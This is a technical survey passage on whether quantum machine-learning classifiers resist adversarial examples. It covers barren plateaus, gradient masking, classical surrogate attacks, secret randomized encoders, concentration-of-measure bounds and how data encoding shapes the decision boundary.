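A barren plateau harms the classifier's owner as much as the attacker, which is the main objection to the premise. With about $2^n$ shots, the standard error of the output equals its typical size. The same is true of the slope with $2^n$ shots for each of the two shifted circuits. With that many shots, the estimated signs of the output and the slope are each still wrong about one time in six. The table assumes a random circuit with angle encoding and 100 microseconds per shot.

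| Qubits | Typical output | Typical slope | Shots to estimate one output | Time for those shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.031 | 0.022 | $1.0 \times 10^3$ | 0.1 seconds |
| 20 | 0.00098 | 0.00069 | $1.0 \times 10^6$ | 1.7 minutes |
| 30 | 0.000031 | 0.000022 | $1.1 \times 10^9$ | 30 hours |
| 50 | $3.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | $2.1 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 3,600 years |

The attacker has to estimate $2n$ outputs for a full gradient and the owner only one for a label, so at 30 qubits the gradient takes 60 times as long as the label. This disadvantage is polynomial, like the one from shot noise. The exponential difficulty affects both attacker and owner, and the owner faces it first, during training. *Connecting ansatz expressibility to gradient magnitudes and barren plateaus* (2021) points out that finding a direction of descent on a plateau may take exponentially precise measurements.

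A barren plateau also does not move inputs away from the decision boundary, because the output and its slope shrink together. The ratio of output to slope stays near $\sqrt 2$ for any number of qubits. With $n$ qubits, an FGSM step adds up $n$ such slopes, so to first order a budget of about $\sqrt2/n$ radians flips a typical label, which is about 0.05 radians for 30 qubits.

The size of the gradient matters only to an attacker who has to estimate it from measurement shots, because FGSM and PGD use only the signs of its components. The state of 30 qubits has about a billion amplitudes, which take 17 gigabytes of memory. A white-box attacker can simulate such a circuit on one large computer and easily read off the sign of a slope of 0.00002, while the owner's quantum device takes 30 hours to produce an unreliable label. Vanishing gradients could protect a classifier only if its circuit were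 too large to simulate and its labels could still be measured reliably.

### Circuits without barren plateaus

A model owner who wants to read labels reliably from a circuit with many qubits will choose one that avoids barren plateaus. Cerezo and colleagues argue that the structure that prevents a plateau often makes the circuit classically simulable. A plateau arises because the circuit's output depends on the overlap between the input state and the measurement operator in an exponentially large space. Proofs that a circuit has no plateau typically show that the measurement operator, carried back through the circuit, stays within a subspace of polynomial size. A classical computer can then do the whole calculation in that subspace.

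The shallow circuit above is the simplest case. If a one-qubit measurement depends on at most $2L$ qubits and $L$ grows only logarithmically with $n$, discarding all gates outside that region leaves the output unchanged. Cerezo and colleagues examined eleven families of circuits proven to have no plateaus, including quantum convolutional networks and circuits with built-in symmetries, and found a polynomial-time classical method for simulating each of them. Some of these methods need a quantum computer to measure properties of the input state before the classical calculation. Angle encoding makes this step unnecessary, since every component of the encoded state is a product of sines and cosines. An attacker could therefore use ordinary backpropagation to differentiate the simulated output with respect to the input.

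Their paper also contains the main replies to this argument. Its evidence comes from case studies, and they do not claim that every circuit without a plateau is simulable. They construct a counterexample, which they call highly contrived, from a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. They also accept that the argument may not cover circuits whose gradients are large in practice, for instance because of a clever choice of starting angles, when no one knows which small subspace is responsible. Even a simulation that takes polynomial time can be too slow to run.

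Another reply is that, for five of the eleven families, the simulation is accurate for most randomly chosen angles but not guaranteed for all. Training could therefore move the angles to a region where the simulation fails, which would hinder an attacker, who needs to simulate the trained circuit. This failure did not occur in standard tests of quantum convolutional networks.

These replies matter more for quantum speed-ups than for security. If a circuit has readable outputs and is hard to simulate, an attacker with access to the device can still measure gradients of ordinary size using the parameter-shift rule, with a number of shots that grows only polynomially. This leaves protection only against attackers who know the circuit but cannot run it.

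### Gradient masking

A defence relies on gradient masking when it resists attacks only because its gradients are useless to the attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine classical defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masking. All nine had claimed to resist white-box attacks. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, and reduced the accuracy of four to 0 per cent. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues did not rely on masking and held up about as well as in its original tests.

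Athalye and colleagues distinguished three ways a gradient can become useless, each with a quantum counterpart. The gradient may be missing or wrong, as when a classifier outputs only a label. It may be random, as when an attacker estimates it from a few shots. Or it may vanish in a very deep computation, which resembles a barren plateau. They addressed the first by replacing the step that causes the problem with a smooth approximation, the second by averaging over the randomness, and the third by rewriting the problem in variables whose gradients do not vanish.

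They also noted that masking is likely if one-step attacks beat iterative ones, if query-only attacks beat white-box ones, or if random search finds adversarial examples that gradients miss. It is also a sign of masking if a larger perturbation budget does not help the attacker, or if an unlimited one does not bring accuracy to zero. An experimenter can run all these checks on a quantum classifier. They would naturally supplement the benchmark on 20 superconducting qubits, which attributed robustness to noise that weakens the gradients. However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some masked defences show none of these signs, so passing the checks would not rule out masking.

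### Attacks by query and by surrogate

An attacker who receives only labels can search for the decision boundary directly. If the attacker starts from $x = 1.2$ on the one-qubit classifier and knows that the input 2.0 gets the other label, halving the interval six times leads to 1.575, which has the wrong label and differs from the original by 0.375. The smallest possible change is 0.371. With many input features, the attacker also has to search for a direction, which takes many more queries but still no gradient. If the owner runs enough shots to return reliable labels, those labels are just as useful to the attacker when the circuit's output is small.

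An attacker can also use queries to build a classical surrogate. *Learnable yet not simulable* (2026) distinguishes surrogates, which learn from data produced by the quantum device, from simulators, which work from a description of the circuit. The attacker can therefore build a surrogate without white-box knowledge, provided the device returns expectation values or enough shots to estimate them.

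Schreiber, Eisert and Meyer (2022), in *Classical surrogates for quantum learning models*, showed how to do this for re-upload circuits. With ordinary rotation gates, the output is a finite Fourier series,

$$f(x) = \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} c_\omega e^{-i\omega x},$$

where the encoding fixes the set of frequencies $\Omega$ and the trained angles fix only the coefficients $c_\omega$. If the highest frequency for input $i$ is $\omega_{\max}(i)$, then $2\omega_{\max}(i)+1$ evenly spaced values of that input suffice. The attacker evaluates the circuit at every combination of these values and solves a linear least-squares problem for the coefficients.

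The one-qubit classifier's highest frequency is 1, so an attacker can recover the entire function from its outputs at three inputs. At $0$, $2\pi/3$ and $4\pi/3$ the outputs are $1$, $-0.5$ and $-0.5$, and the only Fourier series with frequencies up to 1 that fits them is $\cos x$. The attacker can then calculate the slope at 1.2 without querying the classifier near that point.

With a finite number of shots the surrogate is approximate. Schreiber and colleagues proved that it differs from the quantum model by at most $\eta$ at every input, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after

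$$N_{\text{total}} = \frac{2T\|M\|^2}{\eta^2}\left(\log\frac1\delta + T\log 2\right)$$

shots, where $T$ is the number of grid points and $\|M\|$ the largest possible size of a measurement result. The one-qubit example takes about 4,000 shots for $\eta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$. Because the bound holds at every input, it carries over to attacks. Any adversarial example that takes the surrogate's output more than $\eta$ past the boundary also fools the quantum model.

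Schreiber and colleagues intended surrogates for deployment, since a surrogate lets people use a trained model without quantum hardware. An owner who distributes a surrogate also gives every user a model they can differentiate.

The method becomes impractical with many inputs because each added input multiplies $T$. If every input enters the circuit once, ten inputs need 59,049 grid points, and the guarantee at $\eta = 0.1$ requires about $5 \times 10^{11}$ shots. An image of 784 pixels would need $10^{374}$ grid points. *Enhancing the Scalability of Classical Surrogates for Real-World Quantum Machine Learning Applications* (2025) addresses this scaling problem.

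Keeping only some of the frequencies can reduce the work. In *Classically Approximating Variational Quantum Machine Learning with Random Fourier Features* (2022), Landman, Thabet and colleagues sample a few frequencies at random and fit a small classical model to them. They prove general bounds on the error and report that the approximation is efficient for several encodings. It fails if the circuit spreads its output over exponentially many frequencies of similar weight, because a small sample then misses nearly all of the function. In *Potential and limitations of random Fourier features for dequantizing quantum machine learning* (2023), Sweke and colleagues examine when such features can replace a circuit in regression.

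A classical model that performs as well as a quantum circuit on the same task may have a different decision boundary, in which case attacks computed on it are ordinary transfer attacks and are not guaranteed to work on the circuit. *A Comparative Analysis of Adversarial Robustness for Quantum and Classical Machine Learning* (Wendlinger, Tscharke and Debus, 2024) trains such a model, a Fourier network, on the images rather than on a circuit's outputs. To copy the circuit, an attacker has to fit the surrogate to the quantum model's outputs.

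The Fourier construction does not cover circuits with amplitude encoding, but these are easier to copy. If the encoding comes before the trained part, the output for real-valued data is $f(x) = x^{\mathsf T} M x / x^{\mathsf T} x$ with a symmetric matrix $M$, however deep the circuit is. For 784 pixels, $M$ has 307,720 independent entries, which an attacker can find by linear regression from about as many queries. If the outputs were exponentially small, shot noise would drown them out and every surrogate in this section would fail, but the owner would not get usable labels either.

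### Hiding the gradient with a secret encoder

So far the vanishing gradient has been a side effect of the classifier's own circuit. Gong, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing quantum adversarial robustness by randomized encodings*, create a barren plateau on purpose and confine it to the attacker. In their setting a sender prepares a quantum state and transmits it to a receiver, who classifies it. The attacker tampers with the state in transit. The sender and receiver share a codebook of random circuits. Before transmission the sender applies one of them, $E$, and the receiver undoes it with the inverse $E^\dagger$. If the attacker applies a transformation $U$ in between, the classifier receives

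$$E^\dagger U E\,|\psi\rangle .$$

Without an attack, $E^\dagger E$ cancels, so accuracy is unaffected. The owner can use any classifier, including one that trains easily, because only the encoder has to be random.

The attacker starts from $U = 1$ and looks for a gate rotation $\exp(-i\theta_l A_l)$ that raises the loss. Gong and colleagues prove that if the codebook forms a 2-design, the gradient at this starting point is zero on average and has a variance of at most

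$$\frac{2\operatorname{Tr}(A_l^2)}{d^2-1}\operatorname{Tr}(\rho H_V^2), \qquad d = 2^n ,$$

where $\rho$ is the state before encoding and $H_V$ is the measurement operator carried back through the classifier. An exact 2-design takes a circuit of about $n^2$ gates. They conclude that the gradient vanishes as $1/d$, faster than the perturbations of order $1/\sqrt d$ that can already endanger a quantum classifier. For the usual rotation gates, however, $\operatorname{Tr}(A_l^2) = d$. The variance then falls as $1/d$ and the gradient itself only as $1/\sqrt d$, so the two decline at the same rate.

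Attackers broke some classical randomised defences by averaging over the noise, because the average still had a useful gradient. Averaging over the random encoder's codebook instead turns the attack into depolarising noise, which multiplies the output by about $\cos^2\theta_l$ for an ordinary rotation gate. A rotation of 0.2 leaves 96 per cent of the signal and does not move it towards any particular label. An attacker can still sabotage the transmission, since a rotation of $\pi/2$ on a single qubit erases almost all of the signal.

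A second theorem covers an encoder made of separate random blocks of $m$ qubits, which needs fewer gates, a number proportional to $n$. The bound on the variance simplifies to a multiple of $(2^m-1)^{-n/m}$, so with two-qubit blocks, each additional block divides the bound by three. The proof assumes that the generator $A_l$ of each attack gate has zero trace on every block. Gong and colleagues consider this reasonable, but the generator of a single-qubit rotation acts as the identity on all other blocks, so its trace there is not zero. For such a gate, the other blocks do not suppress the gradient, which need not shrink as the system grows.

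In simulations, Gong and colleagues classified the ground states of a magnetic model, the cluster-Ising chain, by phase. They used 4 to 14 qubits, and in the tests of the global encoder, both the encoder and the attacker's circuit had four layers. The variance of the attacker's gradient fell exponentially with the number of qubits for two loss functions, and it also fell rapidly in tests with two-qubit blocks. They measured gradients, not the classifier's accuracy under attack, so the simulations support the theorem but don't show how many attacks would fail. At 14 qubits, the bound permits a typical gradient of 0.011, which an attacker could detect with tens of thousands of shots if the encoder stayed the same and the attacker could see the results.

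The protection depends on keeping the choice of encoder secret, like a cryptographic key. Adversarial perturbations still exist, but this secrecy prevents the attacker from finding them. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows $E$ can decode the state, perturb it and encode it again. They suggest distributing the codebook by quantum key distribution and changing it often, and note that learning an unknown encoder from encoded states generally takes exponentially many samples.

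The scheme also does not protect against the standard attack on a classifier, in which the attacker chooses the classical input, because it secures only the quantum communication channel. If someone alters an image before the sender encodes it, $E$ and $E^\dagger$ cancel as usual and the classifier receives the adversarial example intact.

Gong and colleagues also propose secret error-correcting encoders to defend against attacks that alter individual qubits. The code spreads each logical qubit over $n_0$ physical qubits and can correct an error in any one of them. If an attacker who does not know the grouping changes a fraction $\tau$ of the physical qubits, a fraction of about $n_0(n_0-1)\tau^2$ of the logical qubits suffer two errors and fail. With $n_0 = 5$, changing 1 per cent of the physical qubits damages about 0.2 per cent of the logical ones. Adding more levels of coding strengthens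 the protection, and the number of levels needed grows only as $\log\log n$.

This again assumes that the attacker places the errors blindly. An attacker who knows the grouping can put two errors in the same block and defeat the code there. Gong and colleagues also point out that once the code is public, the code and the classifier together form a larger classifier on $n n_0$ qubits, which is more vulnerable than the original by their bounds.

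## What a high-dimensional state space does to the distance from the decision boundary

The third premise of the robustness argument is that quantum classifiers work in an exponentially large state space. Almost all randomly chosen states in such a space lie very close to the decision boundary, even though the extra room might seem to let a classifier keep its inputs far from it. Their distance from the boundary shrinks as the number of qubits grows.

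### Concentration of measure

On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, 90 per cent of randomly chosen points lie more than 0.1 from the equatorial plane. In 1,024 dimensions, only about one in 700 does. A point's height above or below the plane is one of its $n$ coordinates, and because the squares of the coordinates add up to 1, each has a typical size of $1/\sqrt n$. West and colleagues illustrate this in their review with random points on spheres in 3, 10 and 1,024 dimensions, where the typical heights are 0.58, 0.32 and 0.03.

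The choice of equator is arbitrary, so the points crowd around every other equator too. A crooked boundary that splits the sphere in half has at least as many points near it, because a hemisphere has the fewest points just outside its edge of any region that covers half the sphere. This also counts against the fourth premise, that a complex boundary is harder to exploit, at least for random points.

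Mathematicians call this crowding "concentration of measure". They describe it with a function $\alpha(\epsilon)$, the largest share of a space that can lie further than $\epsilon$ from a region covering at least half of that space. In a concentrated space, $\alpha$ falls quickly as $\epsilon$ or the dimension grows.

The state of $n$ qubits has $d = 2^n$ complex amplitudes whose squared magnitudes add up to 1, so it is a point on a sphere with $2d$ real coordinates. Suppose a classifier takes the sign of the expectation value of an observable with equally many $+1$ and $-1$ eigenvalues. For a Haar-random state, which is drawn uniformly from the sphere, this expectation value typically has magnitude $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, the same size as on a barren plateau. To flip the label, an attacker has to change the probability of one outcome by half that magnitude. A perturbation can't change this probability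 by more than the trace distance between the original and perturbed states, so a typical random state lies at a trace distance of about 0.016 from the boundary for 10 qubits and 0.0005 for 20.

### The theorem of Liu and Wittek

Liu and Wittek (2019), in *Vulnerability of quantum classification to adversarial perturbations*, proved a result of this kind for every quantum classifier, whatever its circuit. They represent a random state by the unitary transformation that prepares it from a fixed starting state, and draw this transformation uniformly from the group $SU(d)$. The classifier mislabels a share $\mu$ of these transformations. The adversarial risk is the share that have a mislabelled one within a distance $\epsilon$. To keep this risk below $R$, the perturbation must satisfy

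$$\epsilon^2 < \frac{4}{d}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{\mu(1-R)}\right).$$

The proof enlarges the mislabelled region in two stages, using the bound $\alpha(\epsilon) \le \sqrt2\, e^{-\epsilon^2 d/4}$ on $SU(d)$. Enlarging the region by a distance $\epsilon_1$ makes it cover more than half of the space, even if it was small at first. Almost every point is close to a region that large, so enlarging it by a further distance $\epsilon_2$ covers nearly all of the remaining space.

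If the classifier mislabels 1 per cent of states and an adversarial risk of one half is acceptable, the logarithm is $\ln 400 = 5.99$, and $\epsilon$ can be at most about 0.153 for 10 qubits and 0.0048 for 20. Better accuracy helps little, because the error rate $\mu$ appears only inside the logarithm. Cutting it from 1 per cent to one in a million raises the 10-qubit limit from 0.153 to 0.244. The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, but Liu and Wittek consider this rare when the classifier has learned from examples.

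These figures are slightly too small. The two-stage proof limits the sum $\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$, and Liao and colleagues restate the theorem accordingly, with a sum of two square roots:

$$\epsilon \le \sqrt{\frac4d}\left[\sqrt{\ln\frac{\sqrt2}{\mu}} + \sqrt{\ln\frac{\sqrt2}{1-R}}\,\right].$$

This gives 0.203 for 10 qubits and 0.0063 for 20. The rate of decline, $2^{-n/2}$, is the same in both versions.

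### Why later papers quote a faster decline

Both West and colleagues and Dowling and colleagues cite the result as a perturbation that shrinks as $2^{-n}$, which is much faster. The difference comes from a change of distance. In the theorem, $\epsilon$ is the Hilbert–Schmidt distance between two transformations $U$ and $V$, the square root of the summed squared differences between their matrix entries. An attacker changes a state, however, so Liu and Wittek convert this distance into the overlap $F = |\langle\psi_1|\psi_2\rangle|$ of the two states that $U$ and $V$ prepare. They do so with the inequality

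$$\|U-V\|_{HS}^2 \;\ge\; 2d\,(1-F),$$

from which they conclude that $1-F$ can be at most of order $1/d^2$. The corresponding trace distance is of order $1/d = 2^{-n}$. Liao and colleagues use the same step for their own version of the theorem.

The inequality fails for a simple attack that rotates the state by an angle $\theta$ towards one other direction and leaves the remaining $d-2$ directions unchanged. Then $F = \cos\theta$, and the squared Hilbert–Schmidt distance is $4(1-\cos\theta)$. For 10 qubits, the inequality would require at least 512 times this value.

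Two states are never further apart, as vectors, than the transformations that prepare them, so the theorem guarantees a mislabelled state within a distance of order $2^{-n/2}$. For a typical random state, the nearest mislabelled state cannot be much closer than this, because flipping the label requires a change in trace distance of at least half the output.

| Qubits | Theorem's limit on $\epsilon$ (between transformations) | Typical trace distance from a random state to the boundary | $2^{-n}$ |
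|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.153 | 0.016 | 0.00098 |
| 20 | 0.0048 | 0.00049 | 0.00000095 |
| 30 | 0.00015 | 0.000015 | 0.00000000093 |

Random states are thus exponentially vulnerable, but the exponent is half of the one usually quoted.

The correction also affects a second result in the same paper. Liu and Wittek asked how many copies of a state a user would need to check that an untrusted supplier had not tampered with it. They found that the number grows as $d^4$. With the same error rate and risk as before and a 10 per cent chance that the check fails, 10 qubits would require about $8\times10^{10}$ copies. With the weaker precision that the theorem supports, the number falls to about 73,000 and grows as $d^2$. This is still exponential in the number of qubits, so their conclusion that checking for such small perturbations could cancel an exponential quantum speed-up still holds.

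### Real data are not random states

The main reply to the theorem is that nobody classifies random states. A 20-qubit state has about two million free parameters, but angle encoding of 20 input values reaches only a 20-parameter family of unentangled states. This family has measure zero in the state space, so a theorem about fractions of the whole space doesn't limit how far these states are from the decision boundary.

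Liao and colleagues illustrate the theorem's limits with images of the digits 0 and 1. If a classifier has a third class for everything that isn't one of these digits, that class fills the whole space except for a set of measure zero, and the theorem becomes vacuous. If the classifier instead divides the space equally between 0 and 1, the theorem applies, but it describes the risk for random transformations that correspond to no image. Liao and colleagues also point out that Liu and Wittek's definition of risk needs a true label for every state, which a picture of noise lacks. Their own definition counts any nearby change of prediction, so it needs no true label.

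A classifier would also be unusable on exactly the states where the theorem proves it fragile, because its outputs there are as hard to read as those on a barren plateau.

Liao and colleagues replace random states with more realistic ones based on generative models. In these models, a trained network called the generator turns a latent vector, a list of independent, normally distributed numbers, into an image. They assume that the images in a task follow such a distribution and that the generator is smooth, so similar latent vectors give similar images. They also assume that no class takes up more than half of the distribution. They then apply angle encoding to the image's $n$ pixels.

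Normal distributions are concentrated too. Under these assumptions, at least half of all latent vectors lie within a distance of

$$\sqrt{\ln\frac{\pi}{2\,(0.5)^2}} = 1.36$$

of one with a different label. For comparison, two random latent vectors with 100 entries are typically about 14 apart. The figure of 1.36 holds for every classifier and does not change with the number of qubits.

The qubits come in through the encoding. In the main case that Liao and colleagues consider, a step of this length changes the image by a limited total amount, summed over all pixels, and the limit stays fixed as $n$ grows. The smallest effect on the quantum state comes from spreading the change evenly. If the total is 1, on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1, the trace distance between the two encoded states is then

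$$\sqrt{1-\cos^{2n}\!\Big(\frac{\pi}{2n}\Big)} \approx \frac{\pi}{2\sqrt n},$$

or 0.38 for 16 pixels, 0.16 for 100 and 0.056 for 784. The decline is polynomial, as $1/\sqrt n$, where random states show an exponential one.

This is only an upper bound on robustness, though. The nearest adversarial example may be much closer, and Liao and colleagues note that some classical networks were 10 to 100 times less robust than the corresponding classical bound. Their result means that a proof of extreme fragility does not apply to quantum classifiers on real data, but it does not establish that these classifiers are robust.

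The scaling also depends on the total pixel change staying fixed. At a higher resolution, the same visible change covers more pixels, so the total may well grow. For instance, if every pixel changed by 0.05, the trace distance would rise from 0.31 for 16 pixels to almost 1 for 784.

### Fooling several classifiers at once

An attacker who doesn't know which of several classifiers will receive an input would want one altered input that fools them all. Gong and Deng (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Examples and Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers*, extend the theorem to a set of $k$ classifiers and random states. They find that a share $R_0$ of the states is vulnerable for all of them if

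$$\epsilon^2 \ge \frac4d\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2k}{\mu_{\min}(1-R_0)}\right),$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ is the lowest error rate in the set. Going from one classifier to $k$ adds only $(4/d)\ln k$ to $\epsilon^2$. With an error rate of 1 per cent, 10 qubits and $R_0 = 0.5$, the required $\epsilon$ rises from 0.153 for one classifier to 0.178 for eight and 0.224 for a thousand.

In the proof, each classifier is vulnerable on nearly all states, so few states escape even one classifier. For example, if there are eight classifiers and each is vulnerable on all but one state in 16, at most half of the states escape at least one classifier. The rest, at least half of all states, lie close to an error of every classifier.

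But these may be eight different errors. Gong and Deng's definition requires each classifier to mislabel some state near the original, but it doesn't have to be the same state for all of them. Two classifiers can therefore have a high universal risk under the formula even if their errors never overlap. The evidence for truly universal examples is therefore experimental.

Gong and Deng simulated two quantum convolutional networks and six variational circuits with depths from five to ten. They reduced MNIST digits to 16 by 16 pixels and amplitude-encoded them in 8 qubits. An iterative gradient attack produced altered images of a 1 and a 9 that fooled all eight classifiers but were still easy for a person to read. The fidelity between clean and altered states was about 96 per cent. If this is the squared overlap, the trace distance was 0.2, over six times the typical distance from a random 8-qubit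 state to the boundary. The attack did not minimize the change, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that digits are as vulnerable as random states.

They also attacked ground states of the transverse-field Ising model, a chain of quantum magnets, which the classifiers had to sort by phase. At a perturbation strength of 0.18, 37 per cent of the test states fooled every classifier in each of three subsets. This share grew roughly in proportion to the perturbation strength. It was lower but still above zero when the attacker knew only one classifier in a subset of three.

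A single fixed perturbation can sometimes fool a classifier on many inputs. This does not work on random states, because applying the same unitary transformation to all of them leaves them just as random and the average error unchanged, as Gong and Deng acknowledge. On the Ising test states, however, a transformation trained to fool the classifier reduced accuracy to about 50 per cent. For digits, the altered images had a fidelity of only about 78 per cent. *Generating Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers* (2024) later proved that universal perturbations also exist in additive form, as a fixed change to the data, and gave a method for finding them. Its experiments were simulations, and its analysis of additive perturbations covers only amplitude encoding.

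### How much of this is quantum

The argument came from classical machine learning. Liu and Wittek based the core of their proof on a theorem by Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody about classical learning in any space with this kind of concentration. Liao and colleagues adapted their latent-space result from work by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi on the vulnerability of any classifier. Both proofs require only a distribution of points and a way of measuring distance, and neither depends on entanglement or the randomness of measurement. In a classical space of dimension $N$, the permitted perturbation also falls as $1/\sqrt N$.

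Quantum mechanics contributes the dimension $d$ of the state space, which doubles with every qubit. How much this matters depends on the encoding. Amplitude encoding represents $N$ pixels with about $N$ amplitudes, so the state space is no larger than the classical space of images, and $1/\sqrt d$ is again about $1/\sqrt N$. Angle encoding represents $N$ pixels with $2^N$ amplitudes, but the encoded data occupy a family of states with only $N$ parameters and leave almost all of the state space empty.

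The difficulty of checking for tampering is more specific to quantum data. Anyone can compare two digital images pixel by pixel, but a user has to measure many copies of an unknown quantum state to compare it with the intended one.

### States that exist and states an attacker can reach

All these theorems are about whether a mislabelled state exists near the original. Whether an attacker can produce that state depends on what the attacker controls. Liao and colleagues distinguish an attacker who tampers with quantum states on their way to the classifier from one who changes a classical input before the classifier encodes it.

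The attacker with access to the states can also use states that do not encode an input. Liao and colleagues describe an attack that works even if the circuit is too large to simulate. The attacker runs the classifier backwards from the wrong label to produce a state that the classifier mislabels with certainty, then substitutes it for some of the transmitted copies. Replacing 27 per cent of the copies is enough to flip the label for the one-qubit classifier at $x = 1.2$, compared with 0.1 per cent for a typical random state of 20 qubits.

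As a defence, they propose measuring each qubit separately, finding the closest state that encodes a valid input, and classifying that state instead. An attack then succeeds only if this procedure selects a valid state with a different label, but the guarantee is weak. For 16 qubits, if the nearest such state is at a trace distance of 0.25, their formula guarantees protection only against attacks smaller than about 0.001.

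An attacker who changes classical data has much less freedom. Dowling and colleagues argue that this is the physically relevant case and that the existence proofs do not settle it. With angle encoding, changing the inputs only rotates each qubit separately, so it cannot create entanglement.

A two-qubit example shows what difference this can make. Let the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each rotate one qubit, and let the classifier measure whether the pair is in the entangled state $(|01\rangle - |10\rangle)/\sqrt2$, counting yes as $-1$ and no as $+1$. The output for encoded data is

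$$f(x_1,x_2) = \cos^2\!\Big(\frac{x_2-x_1}{2}\Big).$$

At inputs 0.2 and 2.8, $f$ is 0.072, so a state on the decision boundary lies at a trace distance of only 0.036. But $f$ is never negative, so no choice of inputs can produce the label $-1$.

A classifier like this would be useless because it gives every input the same label. A useful classifier assigns each of the two labels to some inputs, so an attacker can always reach the boundary by changing the data enough. Robustness therefore depends on how far away the reachable part of the boundary lies.

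Restricting the attacker to classical data removes the exponentially small distances to the boundary, but small input changes can still flip labels. For a random 30-qubit circuit with angle encoding, the nearest state on the boundary is typically at a trace distance of 0.000015. An FGSM step of about 0.05 radians per input flips a typical label and moves the encoded state by about 0.13, more than 8,000 times as far. The distance to the boundary along reachable states falls only as $1/\sqrt n$, the rate that Liao and colleagues derived. The change needed in each input shrinks faster, as $1/n$, because small rotations on many qubits add up to a large change of state.

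## How data encoding sets the complexity of the decision boundary

A large state space does not always give a classifier a complex decision boundary, and a complex boundary is not always hard to exploit, although the fourth premise of the robustness argument assumes both. How complex the boundary can be along any one input depends on how many times the circuit encodes that input, and added complexity can bring the boundary closer to the data.

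If the encoding comes before the trained circuit, the decision boundary is flat in state space, and any curves in input space come from the path the encoded state follows as $x$ changes. Adding qubits adds no curves if the encoded state follows the same path.

### The output as a Fourier series

Schuld, Sweke and Meyer (2020), in *The effect of data encoding on the expressive power*, worked out which functions an encoding allows, with or without re-uploading. Suppose a gate $e^{-ixH}$ encodes one input value $x$. In the basis where $H$ is diagonal, the gate multiplies each amplitude by $e^{-i\lambda x}$, where $\lambda$ is one of the eigenvalues of $H$. If the circuit applies the gate several times, the exponents add up to a sum of eigenvalues $\Lambda$. An expectation value multiplies amplitudes by complex conjugates of amplitudes, so only differences between these sums remain:

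$$f(x) = \sum_{\omega\in\Omega} c_\omega\, e^{i\omega x}, \qquad \Omega = \{\Lambda_k - \Lambda_j\} .$$

An attacker can fit this series to build a classical surrogate. Training can change its coefficients $c_\omega$ but not the available frequencies $\Omega$.

A rotation $R_y(x)$ has $H = \sigma_y/2$, with eigenvalues $\pm\tfrac12$, so the possible differences between eigenvalues are $-1$, 0 and 1. With one such rotation, the model's output is therefore a single sine wave in $x$ plus a constant, the form that the parameter-shift rule relies on. Schuld and colleagues stress that this remains true for very wide and deep circuits, even ones that no classical computer can simulate. The label can then change at most twice as $x$ runs through a full period. With $r$ rotations by $x$, on one qubit or on several, the frequencies go up to $r$ and the label can change up to $2r$ times. Extra qubits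 make the boundary more complex along $x$ only if they add more rotations by $x$.

Schuld and colleagues checked this by training small circuits to fit known functions. One rotation was enough to fit a function with a single frequency, but the fit failed if the function had a second frequency or if they rescaled the inputs so that the frequencies no longer matched. For a function with frequencies up to 5, the fit improved as they increased the number of rotations from one to three to five, and was almost perfect with five. They also proved that a circuit with enough repetitions can approximate any square-integrable function, although the proof allows trainable blocks of exponential depth.

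A frequency that the encoding makes available may still have a small coefficient. Three rotations give 64 pairs of eigenvalue sums, of which 15 produce frequency 1 and only one produces frequency 3. Schuld and colleagues found that in randomly initialised circuits, the coefficients varied less at higher frequencies.

With several input features, each term of the series has one frequency per feature. A circuit that encodes each of $N$ features once has up to $3^N$ combinations of frequencies, so its boundary can be complex overall but simple along each feature. For example, the output $\cos x_1 \cos x_2 \cdots \cos x_N$ divides the inputs between 0 and $\pi$ into $2^N$ cells with alternating labels. This complexity does not protect the classifier, because moving any single feature past $\pi/2$ flips the label.

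With amplitude encoding, the output is a ratio of two quadratic functions instead of a Fourier series. With two features, the boundary therefore consists of at most two straight lines through the origin, no matter how deep the trained circuit is.

### The boundary of a two-feature circuit

Suppose a circuit rotates one qubit by $x_1$ and another by $x_2$, then multiplies their measurement results, each $+1$ or $-1$. The average product is $\cos x_1\cos x_2$. If the training data are the four corners of the square $[0,\pi]^2$, with $(0,0)$ and $(\pi,\pi)$ in class $+1$ and the other two in class $-1$, this average equals the correct label at every corner.

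Now let the circuit apply each rotation three times, with trainable gates in between. If training leaves these gates at the identity, the rotations add up and the output becomes $\cos 3x_1 \cos 3x_2$. Here are the labels that the two circuits give at the centres of a six-by-six grid:

```text
          one upload         three uploads

x2 = π    - - - + + +        - + + - - +
          - - - + + +        + - - + + -
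          - - - + + +        + - - + + -
          + + + - - -        - + + - - +
          + + + - - -        - + + - - +
x2 = 0    + + + - - -        + - - + + -

          x1 = 0 ... π       x1 = 0 ... π
```

The outputs at the corners have not changed, so neither has the training loss. However, the square now has 16 regions instead of four, and the perturbation needed to flip a corner's label has shrunk from $\pi/2 = 1.571$ to $\pi/6 = 0.524$.

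Re-uploading allows such a boundary but does not guarantee it. Suppose the trainable gates in the circuit with three uploads are half-turns about the $z$ axis, one before and one after the middle rotation. They reverse the direction of the middle rotation, which then cancels one of the other two, and the circuit again outputs $\cos x_1\cos x_2$.

Bernstein's inequality implies that a Fourier series with values between $-1$ and 1 and frequencies up to $r$ has a slope no steeper than $r$. A sharper version shows that an input with an output of exactly $\pm1$ is at least $\pi/(2r)$ from the boundary if the attacker can change only one feature. The circuit with three uploads is the worst case under this bound. The bound becomes weak when frequencies grow quickly, as in the exponential encoding that *Quantum Machine Learning* describes. For example, four rotations by $x$, $3x$, $9x$ and $27x$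 make every whole-number frequency up to 40 available. The slope can then reach 40, and the guaranteed distance falls to 0.039.

A boundary with many folds can make a single-step attack such as FGSM fail, an effect called gradient masking. Suppose the output is $\cos 3x$ and the input is 0.1, which has the label $+1$. With a budget of 0.5, FGSM moves the input to 0.6, where the predicted label is wrong. With a budget of 1.5, it skips the whole region of wrong predictions and lands at 1.6, where the predicted label is right again. PGD with small steps stops inside the wrong region with either budget.

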